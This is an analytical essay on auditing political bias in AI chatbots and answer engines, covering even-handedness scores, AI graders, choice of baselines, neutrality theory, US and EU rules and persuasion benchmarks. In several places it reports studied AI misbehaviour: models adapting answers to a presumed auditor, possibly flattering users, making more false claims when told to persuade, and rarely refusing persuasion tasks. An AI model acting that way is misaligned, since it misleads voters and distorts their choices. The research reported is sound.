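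In the 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The scores are not quite comparable, because Claude, Grok and Llama were tested with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

Newer Claude models score higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share an underlying model, gives 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% for Mythos 5 to 2.1% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic revises its evaluations routinely, so scores published months apart aren't strictly comparable.

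Mythos 5.1's higher score came from humorous stories with a political message and requests to convince the user of a position. Few people want either from a search engine, so the higher score doesn't imply that ordinary answers became more balanced.

Anthropic's score also doesn't show which side a model favours. A score of 94.9% means that about 69 of the 1,350 pairs failed. The model would have a small but consistent slant if all 69 favoured the left, but would be somewhat erratic with no overall lean if 35 favoured the left and 34 the right. The grader already records which response is better, so Anthropic could publish the split without any more grading.

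Pairing lets researchers judge each response against the other, so they don't need to decide what a neutral answer looks like. But opposing positions don't always have equally good evidence. If most research supports one side, an accurate model will give that side better statistics, and the grader may mark the pair as uneven.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October post gave Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 a score of 99%. The site, which is largely machine-run, wrote 36 mirrored prompt pairs of its own and used a judge from outside Anthropic. The judge rated the two Claude models tested even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. This outside check is useful but very imprecise, since 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%.

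### How the tests differ from search questions

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that more than 5% of US conversations with Claude on Election Day were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures, where party labels are often missing and voters know little. Answers to those questions may have the most influence, and a general list of national controversies will mostly miss them.

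Anthropic already has a more realistic set of questions. For its April update, it wrote over 200 prompts about the midterms, with three variations of each, such as "Who are the candidates running in the 2026 US midterm elections?" But it used them to test whether Claude searched the web, which Opus 4.7 did 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did 95% of the time. Grading the answers for the parties named, the arguments included and the outlets cited would come much closer to measuring what voters read.

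Another Anthropic test has 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests, and Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them. The test measures whether Claude follows Anthropic's rules on election misuse and does not measure slant.

Retrieval is the other large difference. OpenAI leaves web search out of its test because search involves separate systems for finding and choosing sources. That makes the test cleaner, but a model could get a perfect score from OpenAI's grader and still draw most of its facts from one side's newspapers.

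### Checking an AI grader

Coding 100,000 answers by hand is impractical, so most large audits need an AI grader. Before relying on one, researchers should have at least two people code the same sample independently, without seeing the grader's scores. Their agreement shows how clear the instructions are. If they often disagree, the category needs a better definition, and changing the grader won't help. The coders should then resolve their disagreements and compare their final scores with the grader's.

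The sample should include extra cases that the grader marked as biased. If 95% of pairs pass, a random sample of 100 contains only about five failures, too few to show whether the grader detects them.

A study can easily end up with little double-coding, as the Icelandic evaluation did. Its experts completed 551 reviews of 449 answers, so at most 102 answers had a second reviewer.

Simple percentages of agreement can be misleading when one label is very common. Suppose two graders each call 90% of pairs even-handed but choose them at random. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs without having read anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

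κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, though chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Kappa corrects for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. Here it is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56, which is only moderate agreement. Anthropic reports 0.55. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, two models from the same company, agreed 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.

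Anthropic thinks the better comparison is with people, who agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar evaluation. But this shows that the models are more consistent than people, not that they are more accurate, because two models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake. How often the AI grader agrees with careful human coders matters more, but Anthropic's post and repository don't give that figure. OpenAI says it used its reference answers to validate its grader but doesn't report an agreement statistic.

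Anthropic also compared the graders' overall scores for the six models and found that Sonnet 4.5's and GPT-5's even-handedness scores had a correlation of 0.86. With only six models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.98. For the score on opposing views, Anthropic lowered the Claude grader's threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 to match GPT-5 better, so some of the agreement on that score comes from the adjustment.

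Reading the cases where graders disagree is often more informative than any statistic. The largest disagreement was over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response only said the issue was complex and didn't do what the user asked, while Claude failed such pairs. The grading instructions evidently allowed both readings, and the choice between them changes the score of any model that often gives vague answers.

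A grader can also have high overall accuracy and still be biased toward one side. Suppose human coders have identified 100 left-leaning answers and 100 right-leaning ones. The grader correctly labels 90 of the left-leaning answers but only 70 of the right-leaning ones, and labels the rest balanced, so its accuracy is 80%. An auditor then uses it on an engine that gives 40 left-leaning, 40 right-leaning and 20 balanced answers. At the same error rates, and with no other mistakes, the grader will label 36 answers left-leaning and 28 right-leaning, so the audit will show a leftward slant that doesn't exist. Researchers should therefore publish error rates for each side separately.

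Auditors can also check the grader for a lean without human labels. One test is to swap the party names in an answer and change nothing else. If the grader scores "Party A has no plan to pay for its tax cuts" as fair description but the same sentence about Party B as an attack, it is reacting to the name. When the grader compares two responses, auditors should present them in both orders, in case it tends to favor whichever comes first. They should also hide the names of cited outlets when scoring the text, since models treat the same article differently depending on whose name is on it.

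If all the human coders lean the same way politically, a grader that matches them perfectly will overlook the same things they do, so each sample needs coders from both political sides.

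## Choosing the baseline against which an answer is called biased

The same answers can favour a small party or neglect it, depending on what an auditor compares them with. Each baseline reflects a view of what voters ought to see, so none is right for every study. The list of links is the best baseline for measuring what changes when an answer replaces it. But the list may be slanted too, so auditors also need at least one baseline from outside the search engine.

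In the invented example of the last section, parties A to E received 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the mentions in 100 answers. Suppose they won 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the vote at the last election. Party E has just had a scandal, so the parties' shares of recent news coverage are 30%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 30%. The table gives each party's share of mentions minus its share under each baseline, in percentage points.

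| Party | Share of mentions | Against equal shares | Against votes | Against news coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| B | 25% | +5 | −5 | +5 |
| C | 20% | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| D | 15% | −5 | +5 | +5 |
| E | 10% | −10 | +5 | −20 |

Party E's share of the mentions is 10 points below an equal share, 5 points above its share of the vote and 20 points below its share of the news. A single bias score for the engine would hide these differences. Matching equal shares would require moving 15% of the mentions to other parties, and so would matching vote shares, even though four of the five parties switch between over- and underrepresentation when the baseline changes.

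Differences in percentage points can also give a different impression from ratios. Compared with their vote shares, party E is over-represented by 5 points and party B is under-represented by 5 points, but E gets twice its vote share while B gets only a sixth less than its own.

### Equal shares, votes and news coverage

The case for equal mention is that voters can't choose a party they have never heard of. This baseline also needs no outside data. But more than 30 parties stood in Germany at the 2024 European election, and hardly anyone who asks for a suggestion wants a list of them all. The result also depends on how researchers group the parties. If they merge D and E into one bloc, there are four groups, and an equal share is 25%. The bloc has 25% of the mentions, so the measured bias against D and E disappears.

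Votes and polls reflect how much support each party has, and their figures are public. But past votes would set a new party's baseline at zero, and they don't exist for a new ballot measure. Polls are more current, but publicity affects them. If an engine promoted a party for a year, the party's poll numbers might rise, and the promotion would then look proportionate.

Shares of mentions also compare poorly with shares of votes. An answer that lists all five parties once gives each of them 20% of the mentions. Measured against votes, this underrepresents party A by 20 points and overrepresents party E by 15, even though it is a good answer to someone who asks which parties are standing. Auditors who use votes as the baseline should score such questions separately.

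A baseline of news coverage accounts for some parties being more newsworthy at a given moment, and answer engines draw heavily on news. However, an engine that matches the news passes on any slant in it, and the result depends on which outlets the researchers include. More coverage also isn't always better for a party. The extra 20 points could hurt Party E if they were all about its scandal.

### One audit against four baselines

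Damião and colleagues applied all of these baselines to real searches. In the week before the European election of June 2024, their bots entered six neutral phrases, such as "european parliament parties", into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal. Before the American presidential election in November, other bots searched from eight counties that leaned Democratic and seven that leaned Republican. The researchers also asked longer questions of Microsoft's Copilot, which could search the web, and ChatGPT, which could not. They collected 4,358 pages of search results and about 200 chatbot answers.

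Against equal shares for five political families, all four search engines and ChatGPT mentioned the radical right too often in Europe. On Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, it got more mentions than the other four families combined. For Google, the researchers also calculated how far the radical right's share of mentions exceeded three other baselines, averaged over the five countries:

| Baseline | Google's excess for the radical right |
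| --- | --- |
| Seats won in 2019 | 32 points |
| Seats that polls projected in June 2024 | 30 points |
| Mentions in popular news outlets, April to June 2024 | 17 points |

Google's share for the radical right is the same in each row, so the party group's share of news coverage must be about 13 points higher than its share in the polls. News coverage can therefore account for a little under half of Google's excess over the polls. It can account for all of ChatGPT's excess, because ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than polls or past results would predict but not more than the news did. ChatGPT also mentioned the Greens more than most of the baselines would predict.

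The 17-point excess over the news is the strongest evidence of a slant, because the news baseline already allows for the attention that radical-right parties attract. But it covers only the results whose headline or address named a party or politician. Most results led to general election websites, and on Bing in Europe only 7% named either. The researchers also didn't score tone, so many of the mentions may have been critical. They respond that other studies found visibility can affect votes whatever its tone. That is a fair reason to count mentions, but it doesn't show that these mentions won any votes.

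The chatbot results are weaker still. One of the four European questions was "What are the European Parliament parties?", and a complete answer would list the Parliament's seven political groups. The researchers class two of these as radical right, two as mainstream right and one in each of the other families. Under the counting rule they describe for chatbots, the radical right would get two of the seven mentions, or 29%. Its two groups held about 18% of the seats after the 2019 election, so a complete list would overrepresent the radical right by 11 points. It would overrepresent the Greens too. This effect can't explain the search results, because there the researchers counted each family only once per headline.

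An appendix table also lists June 2025 as the date of the ChatGPT answers collected through the API. If that isn't a misprint, more than half of the European chatbot answers date from a year after the election.

In the United States, equal shares and vote shares are almost the same baseline, because two parties of similar size get nearly all the votes. Damião and colleagues found that search engines mentioned the two parties about equally often, with a small but consistent lean towards Republicans. The baseline mattered more for issues. Compared with surveys of what voters cared about, Google was 47 points too high on issues that were more important to Republicans and 27 points too low on those more important to Democrats. ChatGPT named strongly Republican issues almost twice as often as strongly Democratic ones, which looks like a Republican lean if the baseline is equal shares but is close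 to balanced if the baseline is the surveys.

### Ranked results and reference texts

Ranked results for the same query make a good baseline because the search engine produces them at the same moment and from much the same index as the answer. Any difference between the answer and the list must come from extra searches, the choice of sources, the writing or random variation, so it shows what a user gains or loses when the answer replaces the list.

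A slanted list can make a fair answer look biased, though. Suppose an AI Overview had mentioned the radical right as often as the European news outlets did. It would have been 17 points biased against the radical right relative to Google's own links, but 13 points biased in its favour relative to the polls.

In 2002, Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi used the average of several search engines as the baseline, but comparing engines with each other doesn't reveal a bias they all share. Their method would have missed most of what Damião and colleagues found in Europe, because all four engines leaned the same way.

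The auditor also has to decide what counts as the content of a list of search results. Headlines mention fewer parties than an answer does, so it is better to score the full linked pages and weight each one by how often people open it. If the top result is one-sided and gets most of the clicks, most readers see a one-sided page, even if the other nine results balance it.

A reference text such as Wikipedia is public, keeps a record of every change, and has editors who try to write neutrally. It works best as a baseline for settled subjects, such as historical events, and less well for a ballot measure that few editors have written about. Readers of GPT-4o's default summaries ended up with more left-leaning opinions than readers of Wikipedia's, but the comparison couldn't show which source was slanted. Answer engines are also trained on Wikipedia and cite it, so close agreement may only mean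 that the engine copied the baseline.

### Why no baseline is fully neutral

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI system can achieve neutrality, which they define as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Moderate views are not neutral, because a position halfway between left and right is still a political position. Taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the idea that all views deserve equal respect depends on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. Nobody could confirm that a system was neutral either, because the consequences of its answers are uncertain and its developers' intentions are hidden.

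They also make the technical argument that people with their own opinions produce the training data and rate a model's answers, and that a model that is neutral on average can still favor one side in a single reply.

The argument about values is convincing as far as perfect neutrality is concerned. It explains why equal shares, votes and news coverage disagree, and why more data won't settle which to use. The point about single replies matters less for elections, because random leans in opposite directions mostly cancel out across millions of users. And none of this makes every answer equally slanted. An engine that only ever names party A is biased against all three baselines in the first table. Fisher and colleagues agree that neutrality comes in degrees, an idea they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and they propose eight ways to approximate it:

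| Level | Approximation |
| --- | --- |
| One answer | Refuse to answer |
| One answer | Give related information without answering directly |
| One answer | Present all reasonable viewpoints |
| One answer | Take a side but label the bias |
| One system | Treat all users alike ("uniform neutrality") |
| One system | Mirror each user's politics ("reflective neutrality") |
| One system | Publish the system's known leanings |
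| All systems | Offer many systems with different biases |

Some of these contradict each other. Uniform neutrality requires that

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

where M(x | K) is the system's answer to query x from a user with personal details K, and L is another user's details. Hagar found that a stored note identifying the user as a Republican shifted models' citations to the right. Under uniform neutrality that is a bias, but under reflective neutrality it is what the system should do. For an audit of electoral influence, uniform neutrality is the better standard, because mirroring users can polarize an electorate.

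Labels also have limits. Fisher and colleagues point to evidence that biased models still influence people who know about the bias. Similarly, warnings in Epstein's experiments weakened the effect of a biased ranking but didn't remove it.

The researchers also tested which approximations four models used in 2024 and 2025. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers and Meta's Llama 3.3 in 8%. GPT-4o came closest overall to the behaviour the researchers wanted, but it also graded the answers. A human check of 15 answers from each set of questions produced only 75% agreement, so the ranking of the models isn't very reliable.

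### Factual questions and false balance

Presenting both sides can mislead people. Suppose 19 out of 20 good studies find that a vaccine doesn't cause a certain disease. An answer that gives one paragraph to each side gets a perfect score for equal mention, but many readers will conclude that scientists are evenly divided. This is false balance, which Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism." They also point out that the quality of evidence can differ between political sides, so an engine that must treat both sides equally may have to include worse information.

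Expert consensus is the better baseline for such questions. The auditor checks whether the answer gives the conclusion that most of the evidence supports, with about the right degree of confidence, and whether it mentions serious dissent without exaggerating it. When experts are split, the answer should make that clear.

Many political questions have a factual part and a part that depends on values. For example, the extent to which rent control reduces building is a factual question, even if economists disagree about the answer. Whether protecting current tenants justifies that reduction is a question of values, on which economists have no special authority. Auditors should score the two parts separately, using the research as the baseline for the factual part and a fair account of both sides as the baseline for the values part.

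The main objection to using experts is that someone has to choose them. The experts may share a political lean, and their consensus can turn out to be wrong. Deciding which questions are factual is also open to abuse, since calling a disputed value a fact removes it from debate. In their own test, Fisher and colleagues decided that statements based on the UN's declaration of human rights needed no balancing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did badly by that standard because it offered several viewpoints 69% of the time. Someone who considers the scope of those rights a matter of political debate would count the same answers as fair.

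### Whether refusing to answer is neutral

Fisher and colleagues rate refusal as fair, safe and clear, but unhelpful. They also argue that inaction favours the stronger side, which seems to conflict with rating refusal as fair. Both can be true because a refusal can treat all parties alike but affect them differently. Voters who get no answer have to rely on what they already know, and most have heard of party A while few have heard of party E, so a refusal leaves A's advantage in place. Party E is worse off if the baseline is equal mention, because it loses a chance to become known, but not if the baseline is votes, because each party's existing fame is then roughly what it deserves.

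Refusal is clearly biased when an engine refuses one side's questions more often than the other's. Differences between countries matter for the same reason. According to one table from Damião and colleagues, ChatGPT refused half of the election questions that researchers entered by hand in Austria, Germany, Poland and Portugal, but only 17% in Ireland. In another table, its overall refusal rate is 10%, lower than in any of the five countries, so at least one of the tables must be wrong. The API version refused none.

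The kind of refusal also matters. An engine that describes all the parties but declines to recommend one leaves the choice to the voter and still helps the lesser-known parties, while an engine that declines to describe the parties at all mostly helps the famous ones.

### Mirrored questions and readers' judgements

AI companies' paired prompts use symmetry between the answers to mirrored questions as the baseline. This suits two-sided disputes over values, but on factual questions, making equally strong cases for both sides would be false balance. Comparing five parties requires ten pairs, and an engine could treat every pair equally by being equally unhelpful to all five parties.

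The wording and tone of a test may also affect the result. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) argues that a model's measured lean partly reflects its tendency to adapt to whoever seems to be asking. Fixed questionnaires usually place the leading models on the left. If this is partly because their answers match the auditor's presumed views, an ordinary conservative user could get different answers. Auditors can check for this by sending the same questions from simulated users with different politics.

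Another option is to let readers judge whether an answer is biased. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models. They had 10,007 Americans compare the slant of answers in pairs, without knowing which model wrote which, and gathered 180,126 judgements. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. On average, readers could not distinguish Google's models from neutral. Models from Elon Musk's xAI had the second-strongest perceived leftward slant, although the company promotes them as unbiased.

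This evidence is persuasive because Republicans and Democrats agree. Partisans often think that neutral coverage is biased against them, which could explain why Republicans see a left-wing slant but not why Democrats do.

One of the questions was whether to keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the country should abolish it, and readers rated the answer as left-leaning. A Google model that had been told to be neutral gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that there was no consensus. In general, telling models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans, a result that the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) also reports. The instruction also made people trust the answers more.

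But readers' approval measures how an answer comes across, which may not match its content. Readers can't notice that an answer omits an argument they have never heard. The answers they considered neutral more often used words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", so a company could improve its score by adding cautious phrases without changing the arguments. On factual questions, an accurate answer may look biased to misinformed people. Hall made a similar point to Harrison, adding that constant neutrality could reinforce the status quo. The 30 questions were mostly about values, where readers' judgements are most useful. The study dates from spring 2025, and all of those models have successors, so its ranking of companies is out of date.

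### Opinion change in deliberative polls

All the baselines so far apply to the text of an answer. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes one for its effect on readers. It compares how people's opinions change after they talk with a chatbot to how opinions changed in deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford. Organizers of a deliberative poll survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then answer the survey again. The results are meant to show what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly.

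A baseline of fair discussion is attractive because people who disagree about taxes might still agree on a fair way to discuss them. It also doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which way opinion ought to move.

The researchers took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Half of the topics concerned chatbots, such as whether they should seem human. The others included wealth taxes, energy and ranked-choice voting. They then recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked with it about travel. Nobody told the models to argue for a side. The topic discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the participants in them said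 their views had changed as a result.

Across the proposals, the average shifts after the chatbot discussions were positively associated with the shifts in the deliberative polls, both for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). The travel group showed no detectable association (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). This contrast is weaker than the p-values make it appear, because the travel group had only about 85 people per topic, compared with about 255 in the discussion group, so its averages were noisier. The six models had similar effects.

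Opinions did not converge as they had in the deliberative polls:

| Measure on the political proposals (0–10 scale) | Deliberative polls | Chatbot discussions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in the spread of opinion (SD) | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Change in the gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The increase in spread after the chatbot discussions didn't differ clearly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), so it is weak evidence that chatbots polarize people. There is better evidence that the chatbots failed to bring the parties together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have flattered users where a political opponent would have disagreed with them, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

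They conclude that the matching shifts are a reason, though not a decisive one, to think the models influence people legitimately. I think the evidence supports less than that. They call the benchmark procedural, meaning that it concerns how opinions change and not which way, but they measured the direction and size of the changes. A chatbot that used false claims to push people where deliberation would have taken them would pass their test. A deliberative poll is fair because participants get a balanced briefing and talk with people who disagree with them, and a chatbot discussion guarantees neither.

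A correlation across proposals can also hide a constant lean. Suppose deliberation changed average support for four left-wing proposals by +1.0, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.0 points, and a chatbot changed it by +1.4, +0.9, −0.1 and −0.6. The two sets of shifts are perfectly correlated, yet the chatbot moved opinion 0.4 points further left than deliberation did on every proposal. The researchers should therefore code each proposal as left- or right-wing and also report the average difference between the two sets of shifts.

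A mismatch doesn't prove manipulation either. A chatbot's answer might draw on evidence that appeared after the deliberative poll, or explain a policy better than the briefing did. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed too much since the last poll. They also advise companies against training models to match the benchmark.

A good test of the benchmark would be to run it on a model instructed to mislead people. If that model also matched the deliberative polls, a high score would mean little. Another group of participants could read only the briefing materials, which would show how much of the match comes from learning about the proposals. Until someone runs these tests, the benchmark is most useful for finding proposals where a chatbot and a deliberative poll moved people in opposite directions, so that researchers can read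 those conversations.

### What American and European rules require

American rules come closest to a legal definition of neutrality, but they cover only what the federal government buys. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued by the White House budget office (OMB) in December 2025, sets out two principles for language models. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that models "do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

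This definition depends on intent and disclosure, so an engine that leans because of the pages it happened to retrieve would probably not violate it, however large the lean. The two principles also call for different baselines, expert consensus for facts and some form of balance for opinions, and OMB doesn't specify how to measure either. Hall's newsletter essay *AI's Political Architecture* makes the same criticism of the government's wider effort to require unbiased AI. OMB mentions pairs of political prompts as an example of a bias test, but agencies don't have to request the results of such tests, so an agency could buy a model without seeing a separate test of its political slant. The items they must request include a usage policy and a way for users to report violations. Agencies such as the Department of Energy (2026) have put the principles into their purchasing rules. The memorandum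 expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, has proposed a broader policy that would cover AI products for the public. Under the proposal, a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers a system away from what they request or "reasonably expect" and towards undisclosed ideological aims, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). So the baseline is what users expect, which the agency takes to be truth and accuracy. A company can change that expectation by disclosing its aims clearly and repeatedly, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*.

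Applying this baseline would be contentious. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported that training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers could violate consumer law, though a company may regard such training as removing a bias. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) objected that the policy would make the government the judge of which answers are accurate enough, which would violate the First Amendment. This raises the same problem as choosing the experts, except that companies could also face legal penalties.

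Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An accurate but one-sided answer about a referendum would rarely meet all these conditions. The Digital Services Act is more relevant to slant because it requires very large search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks to elections. But it doesn't specify how often a fair search engine should mention each party, so a regulator who wanted to use figures like the 17 or 32 points for Google would first have to choose between the baselines.

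## What persuasion benchmarks measure

A persuasion benchmark measures how far a model can shift people's opinions when instructed to. In the largest one, conversations averaging nine minutes moved people by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. This shows that current models can persuade, but it is a poor estimate of how much an answer engine changes its readers' opinions, because a search answer is short, the reader asked for it, and the model usually hasn't been told to take a side.

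### The standard experiment

Suppose the topic is rent control. Participants first rate their support from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign them to two groups. The treatment group chats with a model instructed to argue for rent control, a condition called instructed persuasion. The control group chats about something else or watches an unrelated video. Both groups then rate their support again. If the treatment group ends at 61 and the control group at 52 (invented numbers), the effect is 9 points.

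The first rating makes the estimate more precise and shows whose opinions changed. The size of the effect depends heavily on whom the model argues with, because people who already agree can't shift much further. In the largest benchmark, the average effect was 9.4 points among all participants and 15.2 among those who initially disagreed. A benchmark that recruits only people who disagree will therefore produce a larger estimate for the same model.

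### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from British adults. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5.

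These gains were only about 3 to 3.6 points, which implies that the static message alone moved people by about 7 points. A search answer is also static text, so it can influence opinion without a conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but a smaller study could easily miss a 3-point gain.

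Hackenburg and colleagues also compared several ways of making the models more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
| --- | --- |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | +3.5 |
| Conversation instead of a static message (GPT-4o) | +2.9 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | +2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 |
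| Information about the user | +0.4 |

Personalization makes models only slightly more persuasive, which eases the common fear that they will persuade people by tailoring arguments to their profiles. User memory may still matter for answer engines because it can change which sources they cite.

The instruction to use facts worked better than seven others, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. It led the newer GPT-4o to make more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, but this correlation doesn't prove that the claims caused the gain.

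When models made more claims, they also made more errors. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the errors are a by-product of persuasion and not its cause, because one model became no more persuasive when they told it to fabricate information. But that model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was unlikely to detect an effect of false claims.

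A model combining the most persuasive options would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift in opinion.

### Voters in three countries

Effects are smaller when people already have firm opinions. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues ran before the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In each experiment, a chatbot argued for one of the two main candidates.

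Among the more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot promoting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one promoting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the effect also reached double figures in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. The ranking experiments also had smaller effects on voters who knew the candidates well.

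A shift in ratings may not change any votes. One of the journal's referees noted in the *Peer Review File* that someone who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that few people in the United States changed their planned vote. David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, said in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that roughly one in ten switched in Canada and Poland.

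In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. The chatbots also became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. This drop seems to confirm that information matters, though a model that can't mention facts may simply argue badly.

### Ranking the models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the first, the models argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. They raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The control group watched an unrelated video.

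These figures count people who changed to supporting the policy, so they aren't comparable with average shifts on a 100-point scale. The chatbots also had more time to persuade, writing a median of 614 words per conversation. The comparison is fair for a campaign choosing between a video and a chatbot, but it doesn't show that the chatbot's arguments were better.

On the minimum wage, the models' advantage looks larger, at 13.6 points against 5.9. But a technical fault left the campaign video blank, so the researchers substituted an adjusted result from their own earlier study. That study used an older model and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found insufficient evidence of an overall difference. Most earlier studies tested older models, and newer ones may be more persuasive.

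In the second experiment, each model argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). Chen and colleagues describe this ranking as stable, with Claude models generally the most persuasive. But each average combines results from a plain prompt, which only told the model to persuade, and an information prompt, which had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues.

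| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 points | 11.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 points | 20.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 points | 13.7 points |

GPT-5 ranked first with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt. The margins of error are about 5 to 11 points, so the exact order in either column is uncertain. The drop for OpenAI's models is more credible because it also occurred in the first experiment, where GPT-4.1 fell from 17.1 to 12.7 points. A ranking based on one prompt therefore can't show which model is the most persuasive in general, let alone which would have the most influence without being told to persuade.

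All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the liberal position. Claude, for example, had an effect of 26.2 points when arguing for the policies and 11.8 when arguing against them. The people who heard liberal arguments had started with conservative views and may have been easier to persuade, especially on a paid survey site, so the difference doesn't show that the models lean left. Randomly assigning people to hear either side, whatever their starting views, would help separate the two explanations.

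The models almost never refused to persuade. The only reported exception was in the second experiment, when Claude once discussed both sides instead. This finding is useful for understanding misuse, but it provides little evidence about how the models answer people who only want information.

### From opinions to actions

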